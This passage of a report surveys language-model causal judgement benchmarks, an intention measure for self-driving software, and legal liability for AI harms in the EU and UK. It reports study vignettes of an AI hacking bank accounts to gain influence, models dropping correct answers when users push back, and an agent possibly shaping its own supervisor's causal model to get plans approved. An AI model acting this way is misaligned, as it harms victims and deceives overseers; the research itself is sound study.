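Nie and colleagues measured this effect using 144 stories from 20 psychology papers. They collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story from online participants, and two experts marked features of every story, including whether the event being judged was normal or abnormal. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal. The stories also differed in other ways, so abnormality may not account for the whole difference.

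Nie and colleagues used the same stories for an early comparison between people and language models. They labelled a story "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and ambiguous otherwise. GPT-4 matched these labels on 43.1% of the causal stories, compared with 34.7% for answering "no" every time. It also matched them on 41.9% of 62 moral stories. People were more willing to permit harm as a side effect than as a means, but none of the models showed a clear preference of this kind.

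When Nie and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain ten of its mismatched causal answers, it got the facts of the story right every time, so misreading does not seem to explain its disagreements. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so these scores are now only of historical interest.

### How AC-Reason reaches a verdict

AC-Reason, which a later version of the paper renames HCR-Reasoner, combines a language model with a fixed set of rules. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a factory where Janet is responsible for oiling the machines. She forgets one of them. Kate, who works in human resources, notices and knows how to oil it, but leaves it alone, and the machine breaks down. The system decides in three stages whether Kate's failure to oil it was a cause:

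1. The language model lists the candidate causes and the outcome. It records whether each event happened, in what order, and which one the question is about.
2. For each candidate, the model answers five yes-or-no questions. Was the event sufficient for the outcome? Was it necessary? Does it pass the modified Halpern-Pearl definition? Did it violate a norm? Was it the intended act of someone who foresaw a bad outcome?
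3. An algorithm turns these answers into a verdict.

The algorithm has four main rules:

| Sufficient? | Further condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Necessary | A cause |
| Yes | Not necessary | A cause if it came before the other sufficient events. If they were simultaneous, the model compares their responsibility |
| No | Passes the Halpern-Pearl definition | A cause if it violated a norm or was intended. Otherwise, the model compares its responsibility with that of other such events |
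| No | Fails the Halpern-Pearl definition | Not a cause |

Kate's omission was necessary, so it meets the Halpern-Pearl definition, but it was not sufficient, since Janet could still have oiled the machine. Oiling it wasn't Kate's job, so she violated no norm. But she knowingly left it dry, so her omission counts as a cause under the third rule.

Benni's act also falls under the third rule, but he neither violated a norm nor intended any damage, because he was following Alex's directions. The language model therefore had to compare his responsibility with Alex's. It rated Alex as more responsible because Alex's mistake came earlier, and the system gave the expected answer, "no". But in another published example, the model rated a man who slipped and knocked over a lamp as more responsible than others because his slip came later, closer to the damage. The rules leave this comparison to the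 model, so similar cases can get different verdicts.

### What the rules add

Zhang and colleagues first tested the system on 187 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, an older collection of reasoning tasks. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 67.4% to 75.0%, compared with 69.6% for the average human rater. If the answer key records the majority's answer, GPT-4 beat the average rater by predicting that answer better than one person typically does, which doesn't require a better understanding of causation.

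They then built a larger benchmark, AC-Bench. They removed faulty questions and questions about intention, which left 133, and added 30 by asking about different events in the same stories. They used GPT-4o to rewrite these into another 930, for a total of 1,093. Most of the benchmark therefore consists of variations on a few stories.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers as Zhang and colleagues added each stage.

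| Model | Story only | With events listed | With the five questions | With the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 62.3 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 58.8 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o | 58.7 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 64.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.0 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 67.2 |
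| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.2 | 58.2 | 60.8 | 65.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 62.7 | 61.7 | 64.6 | 64.8 |

The algorithm improved performance the most for six of the nine models. Just telling a model to think step by step helped little or made it perform worse.

The algorithm combines the Halpern-Pearl definition with rules about norms and intentions, which Zhang and colleagues took from research on how people judge causes. The ablation removes whole stages, so it can't separate the contributions of the definition and the rules, or establish that formal theories of causation make language models better at causal reasoning. In a further analysis of seven models, sufficiency and norm violations mattered to the accuracy of all seven, but the Halpern-Pearl answers mattered to only four. GPT-4, which had the highest accuracy, was not among the four, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it was using shortcuts.

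### Overdetermined cases

AC-Reason's main results do not include a separate score for overdetermined cases, but we can work out what its rules imply for the two factories. If we treat the broken treatment plant as background, each factory's discharge is sufficient but not necessary.

In the speaker-first version, the speaker factory is the only cause because it discharged first. The other definitions give the same result. The printed algorithm selects the event with the highest order number, which would be the latest, but this is presumably a slip because, according to the accompanying explanation, the earliest event is the cause. Even the intended rule can fail, because the first act is not always the first to take effect. If one assassin poisons a victim and another shoots him before the poison works, the rule selects the poisoner, provided the language model has marked both acts as sufficient.

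In the simultaneous version, the language model compares the factories' responsibility using norms and intentions. If only the speaker factory has a permit, the model could judge the medicine factory to be the sole cause of the harm, even though its waste contributed no more to it than the speaker factory's. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, a permit doesn't affect whether a discharge is part of a cause.

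If the events are equally responsible, all should count as causes. In one example, three customers order coffee, and any one order is enough for the shop to make a profit. One customer, Drew, does not usually order coffee that day. The model judged him no more responsible than the others but answered that he was not a cause. When two people arrived together and set off a motion detector, however, it judged them equally responsible and answered "yes" to the causal question.

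The annotation instructions for AC-Bench count an event as sufficient only if it also meets the Halpern-Pearl definition by itself. In the simultaneous version, neither discharge does, because the two are a cause only jointly. An annotator who followed the instructions literally would therefore clear both factories, as the but-for test does.

Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) tested preemption more directly in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* by turning 25 neuron diagrams into text. Philosophers use these diagrams to show how events trigger or block one another. In the simplest, C triggers D, which triggers E. A would have triggered E by another route, but C blocks that route. A model has to say whether E occurs and what caused it. GPT-4 correctly named C and D as causes and left out A.

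GPT-4 gave fully correct answers for 13 diagrams, and GPT-3.5 for only one. In a later round, which asked for short answers and only the earliest causes, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got 14 fully right, DeepSeek-R1 got 10 and o3-mini got 2. Nine of Gemini's other answers were partly right, as were all of DeepSeek-R1's other answers. Vervoort and Nikolaev could not explain o3-mini's low score, but suggested that the request for short answers may have contributed.

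The answer key combines the intuitions of the philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, those of Vervoort and Nikolaev, and a new definition of causation. Like Halpern and Pearl's, the definition involves removing an event while keeping certain blocked routes blocked. Since Vervoort and Nikolaev developed it by looking for patterns in these diagrams, its agreement with the key is not independent evidence that the key is right. The nine diagrams they discuss in most detail include several cases of preemption but none in which two sufficient causes take effect together, so they provide little evidence about the simultaneous version of the factories story.

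### Newer tests

Models that reason at length before answering made rapid progress in mathematics and programming, but early versions did not make similar progress on causal stories. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the older causal task with 200 harder questions. Some came from MoCa's stories, and others asked whether an event was a necessary or sufficient cause. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini both scored 54.0%, compared with 38% for random guessing. On an object-counting task, o3-mini scored 90.0% and GPT-4o scored 6.5%. One possible explanation is that extra reasoning helps less when the correct answer depends on what most people would say.

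A test with a formal answer key has a different weakness, because a model may learn which wording goes with which answer. In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) try to prevent this with pairs of similar questions that have opposite answers. For example, one question asks whether higher umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and the other asks whether the monsoon season will cause both (yes). They train a model on one question from each pair and test it on the other, so a model that copies the answer to the most similar training question will be wrong. Other pairs reverse the correct answers for each question type, so the form of the question doesn't give the answer away either.

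They tested a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 1,000 questions about each of three causal structures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Common cause | Chain of causes | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Answers with written reasoning | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Reasoning gradually dropped from the training target | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

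Training helped a great deal when the examples included reasoning, but barely helped when they contained only answers. When Wang and colleagues put irrelevant text before the reasoning in the training examples, accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points with full written reasoning and 9.2 points with the gradual method. This suggests that the model still relied partly on wording. The questions concern general causal relations rather than who caused a particular harm.

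*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) reports results for GPT-5.2, the most recent model in these tests, on 454 short cases. Some cases include claims about what would have happened if something had been different. GPT-5.2 rejected only 20% of the invalid claims of this kind, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. It rarely endorsed them, but it answered "conditional" in 92% of cases, meaning that the answer depended on facts the story left out. Chang then had a second model check, without seeing the answer key, whether each final answer followed from the first model's reasoning. This reduced the hedging, which suggests that GPT-5.2 could often have reached a definite answer.

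Hedging is sometimes appropriate in a judgement about blame. The medical experts in *Burrage*, for example, were right not to guess whether the heroin had been necessary for the death. Giving in to pressure is harder to defend. Chang found that models that had correctly rejected a causal claim often abandoned that answer when a user challenged it, and people in a dispute over blame have good reason to challenge a verdict they dislike.

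*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) surveys research on causes in particular written situations. It reports that GPT models have tended to infer causes where there are none, perhaps because writers often state that one event led to another but seldom that it did not. Qwen models have tended to make the opposite error, answering that there is too little information. Models do well on short cases with a yes-or-no answer, but much worse on long texts where several causes contribute to different degrees. Most benchmarks draw on news, Wikipedia or common knowledge, and few use legal or medical records. Logs of failed agent tasks are closer to practical use, but the tasks are mostly simple.

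None of the tests in this section covers the best systems of late 2026, so all the model scores are out of date as a guide to those systems. The scores are more useful for showing which kinds of mistake a new test should check for.

### What agreement with people can show

A model that agrees with people about causes can predict how they will describe an accident, which would help a robot explain its actions or a lawyer anticipate a jury. But agreement does not show that the model has correctly identified who contributed to the harm. People may call Billy the cause because they take the question to be about responsibility, and Wright distinguished responsibility from whether someone's conduct contributed to the harm.

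If a program uses such answers to assign blame, it risks counting the same wrong twice. Billy's rule-breaking would help make him the cause and count against him again as wrongful conduct. The program might also rule out Suzy as a cause, though her weight was just as necessary, before anyone had asked whether she did anything wrong.

A majority answer can also hide disagreement. In MoCa, people were closely divided on 46 of the 144 causal stories, but a yes-or-no key would treat those narrow majorities the same as unanimous answers.

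A program could avoid counting norms twice by asking the language model only about sufficiency and necessity, and leaving norms to a later stage. This would require the model to answer those factual questions reliably. On AC-Bench, the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested on whether an event was necessary were correct between 60% and 83% of the time.

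## Whether causal models can support accountability judgements

A program that answered every question about necessity correctly would still be far from an accountability judgement. Holding someone accountable for a harm means making them answer for it, whether by explaining themselves, paying compensation or accepting a penalty. Beckers treats responsibility as only one part of that wider subject. Besides a sound definition of causation, a judgement on the two factories would need:

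- An accurate model. If one factory's waste would not have reached the threshold alone, Harm := S or (M and T) is the wrong equation, and no definition of causation can correct it.
- Evidence of what happened. Someone has to establish when each factory discharged and whether the treatment plant was really out of order.
- A standard of conduct. The equation does not include what a careful owner would have done about a broken treatment plant.
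- A way to contest the result. The owners need to see the model and the evidence, and someone must have the power to overturn the verdict.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, cites guidelines from the European Commission's expert group on AI, under which people should be able to audit a system's algorithms, data and design, and there should be clear procedures for redress.

### What a formal model contributes

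Formal models help most when someone contests a result. If a judge writes only that a factory "contributed substantially" to the shortage, its owner may not know which assumption to dispute. With a causal model, the owner can point to the wrong equation or value and ask for a new calculation. The same model and context also give the same verdict whoever runs the program, whereas language models have changed correct causal answers because a user objected.

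The factories' equation contains no permits or job figures, so a court can also decide causation separately from conduct and policy, as Wright's three stages require. The court loses this advantage if the program uses norms to pick out causes, as AC-Reason does.

Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong if the model that produces them is flawed. In every night-time fire, the smart home would have failed to start an evacuation, while a group of human wardens would probably not all have made the same mistake.

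### Hand-built models and missing facts

Nallur objects that people have to build HERA's causal models in advance. He also describes a robot that predicts the results of its plans and gives a negative score to any that would break Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A typing error in these hand-written scores could reverse the robot's priorities. Relying on hand-built models and scores is a serious problem for a robot that has to act in situations its designers did not foresee. It matters less after an accident, when investigators know which situation to model and the parties can check each other's work.

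They may still disagree about the variables. One remedy is to apply the definition to each side's model and see which verdicts hold in both. In the speaker-first version of the factories story, the speaker factory contributed to the loss whether we model the shortage as a single event or hour by hour. The medicine factory contributed only in the hourly model, so the parties should focus on how to describe the shortage.

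Investigators can handle an uncertain history in much the same way. Suppose the evidence leaves a 70% chance that both factories discharged at once and a 30% chance that the speaker factory went first. If the shortage is a single event, the speaker factory contributed in both histories and the medicine factory only in the first. So there is a 70% chance that the medicine factory contributed. That would satisfy a civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities, but not a criminal court that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The method fails if nobody can estimate the probabilities, and a formal model cannot supply them.

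### Judging an opaque driver by its behaviour

A self-driving car's software may contain no list of intentions for investigators to read, so Cano Córdoba's method compares what the software does with what it could have done. The method represents the situation as a Markov decision process with the car as the only agent, and the software as a policy, a rule that selects an action in every state.

At each moment before a collision, a program calculates three probabilities that the car will hit the pedestrian. P_min is the lowest that any acceptable way of driving could achieve from that point, P_max is the highest, and P_car is the probability under the car's actual policy. Then:

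Agency = P_max − P_min

Intention quotient = (P_car − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

If the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7, agency is 0.8 and the intention quotient is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. In this case, the car had a lot of influence over the outcome and drove much more like a car trying to hit someone than one trying not to. For a sequence of events, the program averages the agency values and gives more weight to the intention quotients from moments when agency was high.

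Cano Córdoba tested this on a simulated accident at a crosswalk, where a parked truck hid the pedestrian and a puddle made the road slippery. The model had about 120,000 states. If agency was at least 0.5, a quotient of at least 0.75 counted as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The comparison excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since nobody would expect a car to drive like that.

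In the accident, the quotient was 0.73, but agency was only 0.18 because the car could do little on a wet road with a blocked view. The program therefore generated similar scenarios, five at a time, to find out how the software would have behaved in other conditions. It kept the movements of the car and the pedestrian the same but varied the puddle, the truck and the pedestrian's caution.

| Scenarios, including the accident | Intention quotient | Agency |
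|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

After 21 scenarios, both figures met their thresholds, which counted as evidence of intention. This was correct, because Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it could. A cautious driver scored 0.14 after 26 scenarios, which counted as evidence against intention. A reckless driver that ignored pedestrians scored 0.53 after 100 scenarios, so the result was inconclusive.

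In the test, the method distinguished three simple drivers whose designs were already known. Cano Córdoba says that a fuller validation would compare its results with people's judgements of intention. The method also requires an accurate model of the surroundings, and before applying it to a neural network, investigators would have to translate the network into a policy for the relevant states.

Even with an accurate model, most of the evidence comes from situations that never occurred. Agency is generally highest when the road is less slippery and the view is clear, so the program reaches a high-confidence judgement by examining easier conditions than those of the accident. The result is closer to evidence about a driver's character than about what happened that day.

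The method also ignores what the software believed. Cano Córdoba imagines a car that misreads speed limit signs of 30 as 80. The car would appear to speed on purpose in slow areas, although it was trying to obey the limit. Cano Córdoba replies that other road users face the same danger whether or not the car means to speed, because it speeds systematically and not by accident. This is a good reason to take the car off the road or hold its manufacturer to account, but not to say that the car meant to break the law.

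Side effects cause a similar problem. Suppose the medicine factory's treatment plant is working and the speaker factory always discharges. The village is then certain to lose its water, which it would have kept if the speaker factory had stayed shut. Agency and the intention quotient are both 1, so the method reports an intention to harm the village. But the factory's automated agent has only the goal of making speakers, and under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition it did not intend the harm. A scenario in which the factory could make speakers without polluting would reveal the difference, but the investigator would have to think to include it.

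### Agents that model their own conduct

Sarmiento and colleagues want to put an ethical supervisor inside the agent it supervises. This is risky if the agent also supplies the causal model, because training that rewards the agent for getting its plans approved could teach it to write models that favour its plans.

In the simultaneous version of the factories story, the speaker factory's agent could, without writing anything false, add a variable for "the speaker factory's waste alone took the water". Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, that addition would make the medicine factory's discharge the only cause.

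The best safeguard is to have someone else build the model, and to agree on its variables before anyone knows whom they will favour. Cano Córdoba similarly recommends that all the parties should ideally settle the thresholds for agency and intention beforehand. Investigators can also test the agent's policy directly instead of accepting its account of itself, but they would still need a record of events that the agent could not edit.

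### How people divide causation among users, developers and AI

A formally correct verdict may still seem wrong to the people who have to accept it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments on how people in the UK and the US assign causation when an AI system does harm. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it decides to hack bank accounts. Fifty participants rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the AI 80 for causing the losses and 78 for blame, and the user 42 and 45.

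A second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user ordered the hacking, the user's causal rating was 82 and the AI's was 62. When the AI chose the method, the AI's rating was 80 and the user's was 51. The ratings did not change significantly when the AI also chose the goal, after concluding that money would increase its influence over society.

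The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. The table compares average ratings for humans and AI systems that did the same thing.

| What the party did | Causation, human | Causation, AI | Blame, human | Blame, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack accounts | 82 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked accounts as ordered | 84 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
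| Asked the other to make money | 51 | 27 | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack accounts to make money | 93 | 80 | 94 | 74 |

In every row, humans received higher ratings than AI systems for the same conduct. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less autonomous. A person can refuse an illegal order, so complying suggests that they share its aim. An AI that complies may seem only to be carrying out the order.

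The fourth experiment added a developer, who had either ignored a safety test showing that the AI could attack banks or failed to run such tests. Participants judged the developer highly causal in both cases, despite being far removed from the theft. Adding the developer lowered the user's causal ratings but hardly affected the AI's.

In the fifth experiment, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the method, the user's causal rating was 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI system. The user did the same thing in both stories. The ratings came from different groups of participants, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

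This last result weakens the objection that a formal model's causal verdict can depend on how the modeller divides up the case, because human verdicts seem to have the same weakness. A model has the advantage that a lawyer can see the extra variable and challenge it.

The experiments also give a reason not to replace a causal test with people's causal ratings. In a simple model of the story, the theft depends on both the user's instruction and the AI's act, so the but-for test counts both as causes whoever chose the method. Participants' ratings did change with who chose the method, because participants took account of control and intention, which a court would consider separately. Carro and Lagnado present their findings as a description of common sense and do not recommend that courts adopt it. All five experiments used the same kind of crime, so the ratings might differ for a car crash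 or a medical error.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose the user asked only for money and had no reason to expect a theft, and the developer tested the AI carefully and found no problem. The AI chose to hack the accounts, but it can't pay compensation, and it is doubtful that anyone can properly blame it. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is answerable for such a harm, and call this a responsibility gap. This gap arises because nobody could foresee or control the machine's behaviour, whereas the gap in the case of the two factories came from having too many sufficient causes.

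Beckers's definition would make the AI responsible, because his control condition requires only that the AI's program operated correctly. If the AI's theft caused the losses and the AI believed that it could have made them less likely, it meets all three of his conditions. This does not close the gap, because the victims still have nobody to sue. A simple control condition is enough for Beckers's purpose, which is to give AI systems a definition they can use when they make decisions, for example to avoid actions that would make them responsible for harm.

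"Correct operation" is also hard to apply to software that learns. A trained network may perform every calculation as its program specifies and still do something its developer did not want, such as rob a bank. The AI had control if this counts as correct operation, but not if it counts as a malfunction, in which case the developer becomes the natural person to question.

The size of the gap depends on the standard of conduct. In *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two standards. Culpability requires a free choice and actual knowledge of the facts, while negligence requires only that someone caused the damage and should have avoided its reasonably foreseeable consequences. A developer who never imagined this theft could still be negligent if a careful developer would have expected an AI with internet access to try something illegal.

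Even a careful developer cannot foresee every harm. Beckers notes that some forms of responsibility do not always require causation, such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on the ship. Society could give the developer or owner of an AI system a similar responsibility for unforeseeable harms. Someone would then have to answer for the harm, but this would not show that they deserved blame, so the moral gap would remain.

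English law already takes this approach in part. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by a senior judge, published its final legal statement on AI harms in 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce concludes that an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot be liable. For the same reason, nobody can be vicariously liable for it, as an employer is for an employee. But some duties stay with whoever owes them, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. If an AI system harmed a patient, the hospital would probably be liable even if it had used the system carefully.

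Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable for what an AI system does the more the system can do without human input. This is the opposite of the gap argument's prediction that responsibility becomes harder to assign as autonomy grows.

### Proving causation in court

A victim who knows whom to sue still has to prove causation, and the evidence may be inside software that only the defendant understands. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive deals with this directly. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof that they were careless. Under the text from the Council of the EU (2024), the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts must presume some of these in certain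 circumstances:

- They must presume a defect if the defendant withholds relevant evidence that it has to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- They must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
- They must presume the defect, the causal link or both if proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that what they cannot prove is likely.

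The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove causation, and who does not have to explain what makes the system so difficult to understand. Under the preamble, the court should also presume that a product is defective if it cannot record its operation as the law requires.

These rules address the objections about unknown histories and opaque agents by shifting the burden of uncertainty to the party best placed to reduce it. They do not specify what causation is, and none of the directive's eighteen definitions covers a causal link. Suppose defective software started production at the speaker factory in the simultaneous version, and a villager became ill for lack of water. The software's manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the medicine factory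 would have cut off the water anyway. This might succeed if the court used the but-for test. Under the NESS test, however, the defect would be a cause, and the directive would not allow the manufacturer to pay less on the grounds that a third party also contributed.

The responsibility gap also reappears in one of the defences, which frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. The directive lets member states remove this defence under certain conditions, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

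As of early December 2026, the new rules were about to take effect for products that reach the market on or after 9 December, which is also the deadline for member states to put the rules into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing their national laws. Twelve other states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

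The directive covers only some kinds of loss, including injury, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and loss of personal data files. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Claims that someone was careless with an AI system therefore still depend largely on national law.

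In England, claimants must normally show that faulty AI, or someone's misuse of it, caused their loss. The taskforce accepts that opaque systems can make this hard to prove, but considers the difficulty no worse than in other fields. Where several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, it sees no reason courts could not use the principle of material contribution, which they already apply to some industrial diseases. As Mishcon de Reya describes it, the principle covers contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient on their own. That description fits the votes to keep selling a toxic product, but not the simultaneous version of the factories story, where each discharge was sufficient. The taskforce's statement is not binding, and English courts have not yet tested it on a claim about AI.

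Legislation may change the position. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which runs until 14 January 2027, proposes that the UK's product liability regime should cover AI systems. It also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a way to share risk between the parties when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027.
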